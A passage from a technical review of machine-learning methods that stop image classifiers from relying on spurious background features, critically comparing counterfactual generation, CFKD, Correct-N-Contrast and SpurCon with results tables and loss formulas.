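Two student groups at the University of Amsterdam published replications in May 2022. Bagad, Hilders and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of "Counterfactual Generative Networks"*, found that the main claims largely hold. Ankit, Ambekar and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Counterfactual Generative Networks*, confirmed many results but had more trouble confirming others.

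On MNIST digits, classifier accuracy depended on who had trained the generator. With the generators that Sauer and Geiger released, Ankit and colleagues reached 97.0%, 92.3% and 88.4% on the three versions of the dataset, slightly better than the original paper. With generators they trained themselves from the published settings, they got 69.0%, 88.5% and 72.9%. Bagad and colleagues found a likely reason: the masks for some digits collapsed during training into a black disc with a white border, and the classifier did worse when this happened to more digits. They added a penalty for mask pixels within three pixels of the image edge, which made training more reliable and gave an average accuracy of 89.8% on coloured digits. The penalty works because MNIST digits rarely touch the edge, so it adds one more piece of human knowledge about where the object is.

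Bagad and colleagues also noticed that the paper describes training on real and counterfactual images together, while the released code uses only counterfactual ones. On the textured digits, their accuracy was 81.4% with counterfactual images alone and 62.8% with real ones added. Real images restore part of the link between texture and label. Using the released generators, Ankit and colleagues instead saw accuracy rise from 85.1% to 88.4% when they added real images. Bagad's group ran most experiments only once, so chance may explain some of the difference.

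Neither group had the resources to train on all of ImageNet, so both used a version with about 35,000 training pictures. Bagad and colleagues found a similar pattern in the heads, with shape choices at 49.1%, 20.5% and 25.7%. They then tested the classifier on three harder collections that the original paper had not used. Its accuracy was lower than an ordinary network's on all three: 1.4% against 3.4% on unusual photographs, 11.8% against 24.1% on sketches, and 17.2% against 19.2% on pictures with altered textures. However, the comparison is unfair to the method because the ordinary network had trained only on full ImageNet, while theirs had been trained further on the small set. A fair comparison would have given the ordinary network the same further training without counterfactual images.

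Ankit and colleagues report a far worse result on ordinary test pictures, 11.4% compared with 73.1% for the ordinary network. Their setup probably had a fault, because in the background test their ordinary network scored 6.4% and 7.7% on the two kinds of new background, below the 11% that random guessing among nine classes would give.

### Counterexamples to a trained classifier

A CGN recombines factors without regard to what the classifier has learned. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), Bender, Delzer and colleagues instead start with a trained classifier and look for the feature it relies on. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's movements.) Their method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), extends an earlier version from *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors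 with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023).

Suppose a network classifies birds by habitat. The program takes a picture of species A on rocks and alters it until the network classifies it as B. Replacing the rocks with reeds is enough. A teacher then compares the two pictures and keeps the label A, because the bird is the same. The new picture is added to the training set, which had no pictures of A among reeds. If the network had used anatomy, the program would have had to alter the bird, and the teacher would have accepted the label B. After going through the whole training set, the program retrains the network and starts again. Unlike this method, PPI has no teacher to check its labels.

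Bender and colleagues choose which round's network to keep by its feedback accuracy, their term for the share of altered pictures that the teacher accepts as true changes of class. They avoid ordinary validation accuracy, which can be higher for networks that rely on the non-causal feature.

They tested CFKD on five data sets:

- Square: a small square on a plain background. The label depends on the square's brightness, and the background's brightness goes with it.
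- Smiling: celebrity portraits from the CelebA collection with a copyright tag that is more visible on smiling faces.
- Blond: portraits from the same collection, in which few blond people are men.
- Camelyon17: tissue slides with or without cancer, where the hospital goes with the label.
- Follicles: 1,507 pictures of rat ovary tissue. The class depends on the layers of cells around the egg, but follicles of one class are usually bigger.

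For the first four, the researchers used 1,000 training pictures and set the strength of the link at 0.96. An outline necessarily shows a follicle's size, and a rule based only on size would classify 82% of those pictures correctly. The researchers therefore averaged accuracy over the four combinations of class and non-causal feature, a measure on which the size rule scores 50%.

| Data set | Ordinary | Random changes by a generator | GroupDRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
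|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 54.9 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 63.1 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond | 72.7 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

GroupDRO, introduced by Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the error of the worst-performing group. DFR retrains only the last layer, on data balanced across groups. The two ClArC methods find the non-causal feature in the network's internal representation, then remove it or penalise its use.

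CFKD ranks first on four data sets and second on Camelyon17. Bender and colleagues say CFKD was at a disadvantage because the other methods received perfect group labels. But in most of the experiments, CFKD's teacher was another network trained on additional data without the artificial link. Someone with such data could also train the classifier on it directly, and the table doesn't include that comparison. The table also has no error bars, so CFKD's 1.6-point lead over DFR on Blond could be noise.

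The researchers compared teachers only on Square, with a weaker link of 0.6. A person, a program with masks of the causal feature, and the teacher network all improved the classifier, while a teacher that answered at random reduced it to chance. They conclude that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge rather than from more pictures. But a random teacher also adds wrong labels, so this comparison cannot show whether correctly labelled pictures would help without a teacher.

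CFKD still worked when the non-causal feature was perfectly correlated with the label in the training set, because the teacher supplies information that the labels lack. Methods that reweight existing images cannot work in this case, since there are no exceptions to give more weight to.

CFKD helped less when it started from a better network. On Camelyon17, it added 23.4 points to a network trained from scratch, but only 4.6 to a simple classifier built on UNI, a large pretrained model for tissue slides. With UNI, CFKD's lead over DFR was also small, at 1.6 points.

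### New backgrounds from an image-editing model

Newer image-editing models can redraw a background from a written description. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) uses three pretrained models to do this. Grounding DINO finds the object from its class name, SAM outlines it, and FLUX.1-Fill redraws everything outside the outline. The method makes four new versions of each training image. For Waterbirds, the descriptions describe an ocean, a misty lake, a rocky mountain landscape and a forest floor.

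Yadav and colleagues then use the SimCLR loss with positive pairs that each show the same object on two different backgrounds. After ten passes, they train the network on labels, first for two passes with equal weight for each group and then for four with GroupDRO. They use a lower learning rate for the early layers to preserve what the network learned from the pairs.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the standard deviation over three runs.

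| Training | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.8 ± 0.5 | 61.3 ± 3.4 | 74.9 ± 1.8 |
| GroupDRO | 91.6 ± 1.3 | 67.1 ± 3.5 | 76.1 ± 1.5 |
| DFR | 92.3 ± 0.4 | 72.8 ± 0.6 | 87.3 ± 3.9 |
| Decompose-and-Compose | 92.4 ± 0.4 | 78.3 ± 1.6 | 84.9 ± 3.2 |
| New backgrounds with paired training | 92.5 ± 0.3 | 81.7 ± 2.2 | 87.4 ± 3.8 |

On Waterbirds and NICO++, the new method leads the next best by 0.1 points, far less than the variation between runs. On MetaShift, it leads Decompose-and-Compose, which recombines parts of existing images, by 3.4 points. That is slightly more than two standard errors, with only three runs each, so the evidence is only suggestive. The new method also used group labels for training, while DFR and Decompose-and-Compose used them only for validation.

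We would expect new backgrounds to help most on MetaShift. All its training cats are with sofas or beds and all its training dogs are with benches or bicycles, while the test images show both animals on or near shelves. The training set has no exceptions for GroupDRO to give more weight to, and GroupDRO gains only 5.8 points over ordinary training, compared with 20.8 on Waterbirds. In the NICO++ subset, foxes and wolves both appear in all four training contexts. Guessing the more common animal in each context would be right for 63% of the training images, only 8 points better than always answering "wolf". The test images show two new contexts, autumn scenes and dim light, which the researchers kept out of their descriptions. This test measures how well the network classifies animals in new scenes more than whether it has stopped using a strong non-causal feature.

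Yadav and colleagues also tested their method on Waterbirds with parts removed. Without the paired training, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.5% to 89.6%. GroupDRO reached 91.6% without any generated pictures, so the new backgrounds did not help when used only as extra training data. The largest fall, to 85.8%, came from using the same step size in every layer, a change unrelated to the generated images. They do not report GroupDRO's accuracy on the original pictures with their method's step sizes and initial passes, so we can't tell how much the new backgrounds contributed to the final score.

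### When the generator changes more than one factor

All these methods depend on edits that change one factor and leave the others alone. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) explains that such edits are hard because a neural network trained on ordinary photographs tends to use the correlations between features, whatever their causal relation. Editing one feature can therefore change others that are only correlated with it. Keeping everything else fixed is also sometimes wrong. If a person in a picture is made older, the hair should probably change too, and a bird moved into reeds would stand in different light.

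Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, argue that generating such images becomes more difficult as the factors become more strongly linked, which is also when a classifier needs them most. They measure the strength of the link between two factors, such as species S and habitat H, by comparing how often each value of one occurs with each value of the other and how often it would occur after an intervention. If a common cause produces the whole link, setting the habitat by hand leaves the species at its overall frequency, and the measure reduces to twice the mutual information:

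$$C = 2 \sum_{s,h} p(s,h)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s,h)}{p(s)\,p(h)}$$

In the extreme case, half the pictures show A on rocks, the other half show B among reeds, and C is 2 bits. If a perfect generator adds a copy of every picture with the habitat swapped, C falls to zero.

Suppose that in 20% of the copies the generator changes the bird along with the habitat, because it has learned to associate the two. If each copy keeps its old label, a tenth of the enlarged training set is mislabelled. A rule based on anatomy then fits 90% of the labels and a rule based on habitat fits 50%, so training still favours anatomy. If a teacher corrects the labels, as in CFKD, anatomy fits all of them, but the failed copies add more pictures of B among reeds and A on rocks. Habitat then fits 60% of the labels, and C is 0.06 bits. A modest rate of complete failures therefore does limited harm in either case. If every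 copy failed, the teacher's corrections would restore the full link between habitat and label.

Partial failures can be worse, since they may leave the same clue in every copy. Sauer and Geiger found that before CGN training, U2-Net's masks for elephants could include parts of trees. If these remain in the mask, the shape head can learn to recognise elephants by the outline of a tree, however often the texture and background change. The shape head is less affected when background gets into the texture. For a small bird in the sky, the texture network may also draw sky, but the texture's label is random with respect to the shape. Sauer and Geiger show examples of such faults and trained the shape network to exaggerate the relevant object, but they judged the ImageNet pictures by eye, and the classifier's accuracy is only an indirect check. They also say that the split into object and background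 fails for complex scenes and for medical images, where a change of scanner, for example, affects every pixel.

Reddy and colleagues object that a CGN can change only its three fixed factors. Their generator can change any labeled attribute, and it uses contrastive losses to distinguish the features that should change from those that should stay the same. The method therefore requires that someone has already labeled the non-causal feature.

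CFKD checks its images most directly, since the teacher judges every altered picture. According to the 2023 version, *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, the method tolerates a teacher's mistakes about as well as ordinary training tolerates wrong labels. But the teacher can't make up for a poor generator. Bender and colleagues note that some generators turn one common combination into the other, such as A on rocks into B among reeds, which adds nothing new. On Camelyon17, CFKD reached 78.7% accuracy with their generator, SCE, but only 48.4%, 50.8% and 55.3% with three older ones. Ordinary training also reached 55.3%.

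To prevent such failures, SCE restricts each edit to a single feature and stops later edits from changing that feature again, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). It also smooths the classifier's gradients, so that the search doesn't end in tiny changes that alter the classifier's answer but nothing visible in the image. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) reports that only about 2% of the edits changed the classifier's answer when the smoothing was switched off. The main text on CFKD doesn't state whether SCE's underlying image model was trained on the same correlated pictures as the classifier. This matters for the experiment with a perfect link, where a model trained on those pictures would have had no examples of the missing combinations.

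Yadav and colleagues protect the object by pasting its original pixels back onto the new background, with a slightly shrunken and blurred outline. The body of the bird therefore stays the same, though the model may redraw its edge. If the outline includes some of the old background, that piece appears in every version, and the paired training rewards the network for using it. Yadav and colleagues also run the detector again and discard any picture in which it no longer finds the object. This check would not catch a changed bill or a second bird added to the background. On Waterbirds it seems to have discarded nothing, because the published image counts after generation are exactly five times the original counts in every group.

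According to the paper, each new picture's group depends on its new background. Two of the four descriptions specify land, so the number of waterbirds on land should have risen from 56 to about 2,200. But the published table lists 280, as if each new picture had kept the group of its source. If training used those groups, 112 of the 280 "waterbirds on land" would have been in front of water.

Researchers can test a generator by adding a known non-causal feature to the images. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) uses chest X-rays with a black dot, 9 pixels in radius, at the centre of 90% of the images of sick patients and only a few of the images of healthy ones. If a generator removes the dot while turning a sick lung into a healthy one, the edit reproduces the correlation. For real photographs, a person would have to compare each picture before and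 after the edit. None of the papers on CGN, CFKD and redrawn backgrounds reports how often an edit changed only the intended factor. Checking 300 randomly chosen edits would estimate a failure rate of 20% to within about 5 percentage points.

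## Contrastive learning that pairs images across non-causal features

A training set often contains some of the images that a generator would otherwise have to produce. For example, the Waterbirds training set has 56 images of waterbirds on land, and a contrastive loss can pull their representations towards those of waterbirds on water. But class labels alone are not enough to identify these images.

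Standard contrastive learning avoids this problem by pairing two crops of one photograph, but both crops usually show the same background. Qiang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters in *Interventional Contrastive Learning with Meta Semantic Regularizer*, using COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. They used only photographs with a single object, drawn from 30 kinds of object, and treated the inside of the box as the foreground. They trained SimCLR and BYOL, a similar method without negative pairs, on either full photographs or foregrounds, and tested each network on both.

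Networks trained on full photographs did better on full photographs than on foregrounds, so the background was helping them. Networks trained on foregrounds did better on foregrounds. Part of this pattern arises because networks usually do best on the kind of picture they were trained on. Training and testing on foregrounds also beat training and testing on full photographs, which is better evidence that backgrounds interfere with learning. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the background, because a picture cropped to its object is easier to classify.

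Qiang and colleagues suggest that the negative pairs make the problem worse. Suppose one training picture shows bird species A on rocks and another in the same batch shows A among reeds. SimCLR doesn't use labels, so it treats the second picture as a negative and pushes their representations apart. The pictures share a species but not a habitat, so the network can separate them by giving anatomy less weight. The two crops of the first picture can still stay close because both show rocks. This argument applies when backgrounds vary within a species. If nearly every A sits on rocks, most of these false negatives share the habitat too, and pushing them apart weakens both features.

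### Adjusting for a background that nobody recorded

The adjustment formula for P(Y|do(x)) requires a record of each picture's background, which Qiang and colleagues don't have. Their causal graph contains two views of a photograph, one of which serves as the other's label, and the semantic features that the network extracts. These features include the background, which is a confounder because it influences both views and can make them similar for the wrong reason. The method uses groups of the network's channels in place of recorded backgrounds.

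A small extra network looks at the photograph and produces n lists of weights, a₁ to aₙ, with one weight per channel. One list might emphasise channels that respond to feathers and another those that respond to water. Let Z and Z⁺ be the representations of the two views and Z_k those of the negatives. The method then calculates

$$P(Y|do(X)) \approx \sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{1}{n}\;\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(Z,\,a_t\odot Z^+)/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(Z,\,a_t\odot Z^+)/\tau)+\sum_k\exp(\mathrm{sim}(Z,Z_k)/\tau)}$$

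and adds the negative logarithm of this quantity to the ordinary contrastive loss. Most experiments used n = 6. Training alternates between the two networks. The main network learns with the current weights, and then the small one changes its weights so that the main network's next step would lower the contrastive loss further. Another term keeps the n lists different from one another.

This has the form of the adjustment formula, but each feature group gets the weight 1/n regardless of its frequency in the data. The method also doesn't identify which groups represent background. The small network learns by lowering the contrastive loss, and a shared background lowers it just as a shared bird does. Qiang and colleagues say that the features shared by two views include both.

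On COCO, networks trained on full photographs with the extra term did about equally well on full photographs and foregrounds, which is the method's aim. The gains on standard benchmarks were small. With a linear probe on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 69.3% to 70.9% for SimCLR and from 74.3% to 75.4% for BYOL. On four collections of smaller pictures, the term improved four existing methods by between 0.4 and 3.4 points, and half of the sixteen gains were below 1 point. The researchers suggest that very small pictures contain little background, which fits the average gains of 0.8 points for pictures of 32 × 32 pixels and 1.5 for the larger ones. But the benchmarks have the same kinds of background in training and testing, so they can't show whether the gains come from relying less on background.

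A more recent method, by Yuan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CouCE*, builds a dictionary of background features during training. It is for image retrieval, where the network has to find other pictures of the same species. The dictionary holds 2,048 recent representations, with each channel multiplied by a gate:

$$w = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r-1))}, \qquad r = \frac{\text{variance within classes}}{\text{variance between classes}}$$

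For each image, the method combines the most similar dictionary entries into a background vector. A penalty pushes the image's representation to be perpendicular to that vector.

The gate seems to select the wrong backgrounds. For example, a channel might be 1 for rocks and 0 for reeds, with two equally common species. If 95% of one species and 5% of the other sit on rocks, the variance is 0.0475 within classes and 0.2025 between them, so r is 0.23 and the gate is 0.32. If half of each species sits on rocks, the variance between classes is zero and the gate is 1. The dictionary therefore gives most weight to backgrounds that are unrelated to the species, which are the least likely to mislead a classifier. The gate also never reaches zero, because r is never negative and w is therefore at least 0.27.

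Yuan and colleagues derive their method from the interventional formula, which weights each background b by its overall frequency P(b). But they describe the weights they compute as an approximation of the probability of b given the picture, which is the weighting used in ordinary conditioning. On CUB, the background module raised the share of searches whose first result was the right species from 71.14% to 72.32%, but they report no test with swapped backgrounds.

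### Using a first network's mistakes

*Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) first trains an ordinary classifier and uses its predictions as a substitute for background labels. If that classifier relies mostly on the background, it will misclassify a waterbird on land as a landbird, and the error indicates that the background is land.

Eight pictures are enough to show how the method (CNC) works:

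| Pictures | Class | Background | First network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1, W2, W3 | waterbird | water | waterbird |
| W4 | waterbird | land | landbird |
| L1, L2, L3 | landbird | land | landbird |
| L4 | landbird | water | waterbird |

In the second stage, a new network learns from pairs of images. Images in a positive pair have the same class but got different answers from the first network, while images in a negative pair got the same answer but have different classes. For W1, the only positive is W4, which shows the same kind of bird on a different background. The only negative is L4, which shows a different kind of bird on the same background. The background can't help the new network match W1 with W4 or separate W1 from L4, so the network has to use the bird for both.

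The eight pictures form 28 pairs, of which CNC uses six as positives and six as negatives. It leaves out pairs that match in both respects, such as W1 and W2, and pairs that differ in both, such as W1 and L1, because a network could handle either kind using background alone. Every pair it uses contains W4 or L4, so a training set without such exceptions would provide no pairs to use.

For an anchor picture with representation z, M positives and N negatives, the loss is

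$$L_{con} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{\exp(z\cdot z_m^+/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp(z\cdot z_j^+/\tau)+\sum_{n=1}^{N}\exp(z\cdot z_n^-/\tau)}$$

The vectors have length 1, so each product is a cosine similarity. On Waterbirds, τ is 0.1. If the similarity is 0.2 between W1 and W4 and 0.8 between W1 and L4, the exponentials are 7.4 and 2,981, and the loss is 6.0. If training reverses the two similarities, the loss falls to 0.002. The full objective is λL_con + (1 − λ)L_cls, with λ = 0.75, so the network learns to classify at the same time. The program also repeats the comparisons with anchors and positives swapped, which doubles their number.

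The choice of pairs turned out to be essential. Zhang and colleagues varied it and measured worst-group accuracy in per cent on Waterbirds and on the task of recognising blond hair in the CelebA portraits:

| Positives | Negatives | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | Different class | 62.3 | 61.5 |
| Same class, different answer | Different class | 82.2 | 79.2 |
| Same class, different answer | Same answer | 86.1 | 75.0 |
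| Same class, different answer | Different class, same answer | 88.5 | 88.8 |

Pairing by class alone did no better on Waterbirds than ordinary training, which scored 62.6%. This is because, if 95% of waterbirds are on water, two drawn at random have the same background about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905).

CNC also leaves out SimCLR's small extra network, because that network can let the representation before it keep information that the loss would otherwise remove, such as the background. When Zhang and colleagues added the network, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.5% to 82.4%.

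### Why closer representations should help the worst group

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for pulling these pairs together. For two groups g and g′ of the same class, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, they define the alignment loss as the average distance between their representations:

$$L_{align}(g,g') = \frac{1}{n_g\,n_{g'}}\sum_{x\in g}\sum_{x'\in g'}\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2$$

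Here n_g is the number of training pictures in group g. Let L_align(y) be the largest of these values within class y. Their theorem says that, with probability 1 − δ,

$$L_{wg}(y)-L_{avg}(y)\;\le\; B\,C_1\,L_{align}(y)+\max_g C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(|G_y|/\delta)}{n_g}}$$

The left side is the gap between the worst group's loss and the average loss in the class. B limits the size of the weights in the final linear layer, C₁ limits how fast the loss changes with that layer's output, C₂ is the largest possible loss, and |G_y| is the number of groups in the class.

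The first term limits the difference between the two groups' average training losses. If the representations of two pictures of the same class are a distance d apart, the final layer's outputs differ by at most B × d, and the losses by at most B × C₁ × d. Averaging over all pairs gives the limit. The second term allows for the difference between a group's training pictures and all the pictures it could contain.

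For Waterbirds, the second term is so large that the bound is of little use. The smallest group has 56 pictures, so with two groups per class and δ = 0.05, the term is 0.73 × C₂, and the gap can never exceed C₂ anyway. The proof also applies an inequality for averages of independent samples as if the network had been fixed before the training pictures were drawn. But a trained network has been fitted to those pictures, so its loss on them can be much lower than on new ones.

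The bound also limits only the gap, so a network that does equally badly on both groups can satisfy it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with the alignment loss, the average distance on Waterbirds fell from 0.60 to 0.22. Worst-group accuracy hardly changed (88.9% against 88.5%), but average accuracy fell from 90.9% to 82.3%. The alignment loss has no negative pairs, so nothing in it keeps the two classes apart. Alignment is also a loose guide to worst-group accuracy. Pairing by class alone gave a distance of 0.69, not much above CNC's 0.60, but its worst-group accuracy was 26 points lower.

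### Results on four data sets

Zhang and colleagues compared CNC with several methods that also begin with an ordinary classifier. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a second network and gives extra weight to the images that the first one got wrong. GEORGE clusters the first network's representations and runs GroupDRO on those clusters in place of the true groups that GroupDRO normally uses. Predictive Group Invariance (PGI) infers groups from the first network and trains the second to make similar predictions across them.

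The data sets include coloured digits, in which 99.5% of training pictures have the colour that goes with their class, and CivilComments, which contains online comments labelled as toxic or not. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 62.6 | 47.7 | 58.6 |
| GEORGE | 76.4 | 76.2 | 54.9 | – |
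| PGI | 73.5 | 79.5 | 85.3 | – |
| JTT | 74.5 | 83.8 | 81.5 | 69.3 |
| CNC | 77.4 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 68.9 |
| GroupDRO, true groups | 78.5 | 89.9 | 88.9 | 69.8 |

CNC comes close to GroupDRO on all four data sets without group labels for the training images. Zhang and colleagues claim an average gain of 3.6 points over JTT, the second-best method overall, but the average gain over the best competitor on each data set is 2.2 points. On CelebA, they report a gain of 7.7 points in their introduction, but PGI is only 3.5 points behind. Some of the competitors' figures come from earlier papers, so the researchers did not tune every method under the same conditions.

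The improvement came with lower average accuracy, which fell from 97.3% with ordinary training to 90.9% on Waterbirds, and from 92.1% to 81.7% on CivilComments. Some loss is expected, because background predicts the class for most pictures, but GroupDRO lost less on CivilComments, where its average accuracy was 89.0%.

When Zhang and colleagues gave CNC the true groups, it beat GroupDRO by only 0.2 points on Waterbirds and 0.3 on CelebA. The contrastive loss therefore adds little when the groups are known, and seems to help mainly when they are uncertain. On the coloured digits, the researchers replaced a share of the true colours at random. With no replacements, CNC scored 80.6% and JTT 78.4%, a difference within the variation between runs. With 10% replaced, CNC scored 61.3% and JTT 53.8%, and with 25% replaced, they scored 53.2% and 43.6%.

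These are hard tests, because only about 0.5% of the digits have an unusual colour. If replacements come evenly from the five colours, replacing 10% of the labels gives about 8% of the pictures the wrong colour label, or about sixteen false exceptions for every real one. CNC still did far better than ordinary training.

### When the first network's mistakes mislead

CNC depends on the first network making mistakes that come from the non-causal feature. If this network has memorised all the labels in the eight-picture example, its answer matches the class for every picture. No two pictures then have the same class but different answers, so there are no positive pairs.

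Zhang and colleagues prevent memorisation by stopping the first network's training early or by strongly penalising large weights. The strong weight penalty hurt the worst group in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, but it is useful here because a network that relies on the background detects backgrounds well, even though it classifies birds badly. Zhang and colleagues choose the first network by looking for the largest gap between average and worst-group accuracy on the validation set, and they tune the second by its worst-group accuracy there. Both steps require background labels for the validation pictures. CNC therefore still needs a person to identify the background as non-causal and label it in a smaller set of pictures.

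They report that the first network predicted the background correctly for 94.7% of the Waterbirds pictures. If that figure refers to the training set, a network that had memorised every class label would score 95%, because class and background agree that often. The relevant figure is how many of the exceptions, where class and background disagree, the network misclassifies. Random noise in the colour labels doesn't test this either, since it mostly adds false exceptions, whereas a first network that is too good misses real ones.

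Even a good background detector produces many wrong pairs when exceptions are rare. If 950 of 1,000 waterbirds are on water and the first network recognises 95% of backgrounds correctly, it puts about 48 of the birds on water into the land group, along with about 48 of the 50 birds on land. Half of the waterbirds in that group are then on water. Pictures with wrong class labels cause a similar problem. If a landbird has the label "waterbird", the first network may correctly predict "landbird", and CNC will then treat the picture as a valuable exception and pull its representation towards those of the waterbirds.

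CNC can also miss a second non-causal feature. Suppose that all the waterbird pictures, including W4, have a blue tint, that all the landbird pictures have a yellow one, and that the first network uses only the background. W1 and W4 are both blue and L4 is yellow, so the second network can match the positive pair and separate the negative pair by tint, without using the bird. CNC would remove the background feature and strengthen the tint feature. Zhang and colleagues' picture collections each have one designated non-causal feature, so they don't test this case. CivilComments comes closest, with mentions of eight demographic groups, and it is the only data set on which CNC did not beat JTT. But it consists of text, and the difference is only 0.4 points.

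In medical data, the first network's mistakes may identify only the rarer class. *SpurCon*, a 2026 study of medical images, gives an example from ISIC 2020, a collection of skin photographs, some of which include a ruler. An ordinary classifier reached 98.2% average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy was zero. Harmless lesions make up 98.2% of the test pictures, so the classifier was evidently calling almost everything harmless. A network like this gets malignant lesions wrong with or without a ruler, so we can't learn anything about the ruler from its mistakes.

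### Asking an expert for a few examples

In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) therefore get the information from a person. Besides ISIC and Waterbirds, they use CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, where the task is to recognise pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The non-causal feature is a support device, such as the tube that doctors insert to drain the air. A network that learns to recognise the tube will find patients who are already being treated and may miss those who still need treatment.

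An expert picks ten pictures for each combination of class (sick or healthy) and device (present or absent), 40 in all. A large pretrained network, which stays unchanged, turns each picture into a representation. The program averages the 20 representations with a device and the 20 without one, then labels every other training picture as with or without a device according to which average its representation is closer to. Because each average contains equal numbers of pictures of sick and healthy people, the difference between the two should mostly reflect the device.

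Finding the 40 pictures may take longer than labelling them. Of the 17,492 X-rays without findings available for training and validation, only 221 show a device. Someone looking through these X-rays at random would have to check about 790 to find ten with a device.

The inferred labels have an AUC of 0.973 on CheXpert, 0.954 on Waterbirds and 0.809 on ISIC. Despite the high AUC on CheXpert, the program mislabeled more than half of the X-rays that show pneumothorax but no device, which are the exceptions most needed for training. In the published counts, the recorded labels put 690 X-rays in this group, but the program assigned only 307 to it, so it must have given at least 383 of the 690 a false device label.

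The next step is a contrastive loss that treats three kinds of positive pair differently:

$$L = \sum_i\sum_{k=1}^{3}-\frac{\alpha_k}{|P_k(i)|}\sum_{p\in P_k(i)}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_p)/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_a)/\tau)}$$

For picture i, P₁ contains pictures of the same patient with the same class but a different device label, and has the weight α₁ = 4. P₂ contains pictures with the same patient, class and device label, with α₂ = 2, and P₃ contains pictures of other patients with the same class, with α₃ = 1. Since the loss averages within each set, each pair in a small set gets more weight. If P₁ has one picture and P₃ has 60, the pair in P₁ has 240 times the weight of a pair in P₃. This loss trains only a small network on top of the frozen one, and a logistic regression then classifies the small network's output.

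Waterbirds has no patients, so Nadir and colleagues use the bird's species instead. This gives the method extra information about the causal feature, because the species determines whether a bird is a waterbird.

The table compares SpurCon with other methods by worst-group accuracy in per cent, and by AUC for the medical data. The reweighted baseline is a logistic regression on the frozen representations. It gives rarer groups more weight, using the device labels inferred from the expert's examples. Contrastive Adapters is a later method by two of CNC's developers.

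| Training | Waterbirds | CheXpert | CheXpert AUC | ISIC | ISIC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 58.1 | 35.6 | 0.690 | 0.0 | 0.863 |
| Logistic regression, reweighted | 79.4 | 71.0 | 0.888 | 58.6 | 0.835 |
| JTT | 84.5 | 57.3 | 0.787 | 51.0 | 0.872 |
| DFR | 82.2 | 58.6 | 0.755 | 26.9 | 0.858 |
| Contrastive Adapters | 77.7 | 50.8 | 0.720 | 24.6 | 0.805 |
| SpurCon | 87.1 | 73.0 | 0.889 | 65.0 | 0.848 |

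SpurCon has the best worst-group accuracy on all three data sets. On CheXpert, however, the reweighted logistic regression gains 35.4 points over the plain one, compared with 37.4 for SpurCon, and their AUCs are practically the same. Most of the gain there came from the expert's examples, and little from the contrastive loss. The reweighted regression is also the fairest comparison, because it uses the same frozen network and inferred labels as SpurCon. JTT and DFR used a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, while SpurCon used one pretrained on biomedical images.

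On ISIC, SpurCon's AUC is slightly lower than that of the plain logistic regression, so it is no better at ranking malignant lesions above harmless ones. Much of the rise in worst-group accuracy from 0% to 65.0% could come from calling more lesions malignant. The comparison with the reweighted regression, whose worst-group accuracy was 58.6%, is more informative. SpurCon's is 6.4 points higher, but it varies by 3.8 points (one standard deviation) between training runs. The reweighted regression's worst group was almost certainly harmless lesions with a ruler, because 58.6% isn't a possible score for either malignant group (27 and 88 test pictures) and the average of 74.8% rules out harmless lesions without a ruler. It therefore wrongly called about 41% of the harmless lesions with a ruler malignant.

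The method tolerates some mistakes by the expert. Worst-group accuracy on ISIC was 64.0% with 10% of the expert's labels wrong and 58.9% with 20% wrong. The second figure is about the same as that of the reweighted regression with correct labels. Accuracy fell to 54.7% when Nadir and colleagues corrupted 20% of the inferred labels directly.

The benefit of pairing pictures of the same patient is less clear. On an artificial data set with known backgrounds, giving these pairs the highest weight raised worst-group accuracy from about 60% to 80.7%. On ISIC, raising α₁ from 4 to 50,000 changed the validation result only from 67.5% to 67.7%. Nadir and colleagues conclude that the method isn't sensitive to the exact weights. A simpler explanation is that such pairs rarely occurred. For both medical data sets, the researchers filled each training batch to cover all combinations of class and non-causal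 feature, without trying to include several pictures of one patient. Also, when only one of a patient's two X-rays shows the tube, the X-rays come from different times, often before and after treatment, so the lung may have changed too.

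## Contrastive pairs of the same image on different scanners

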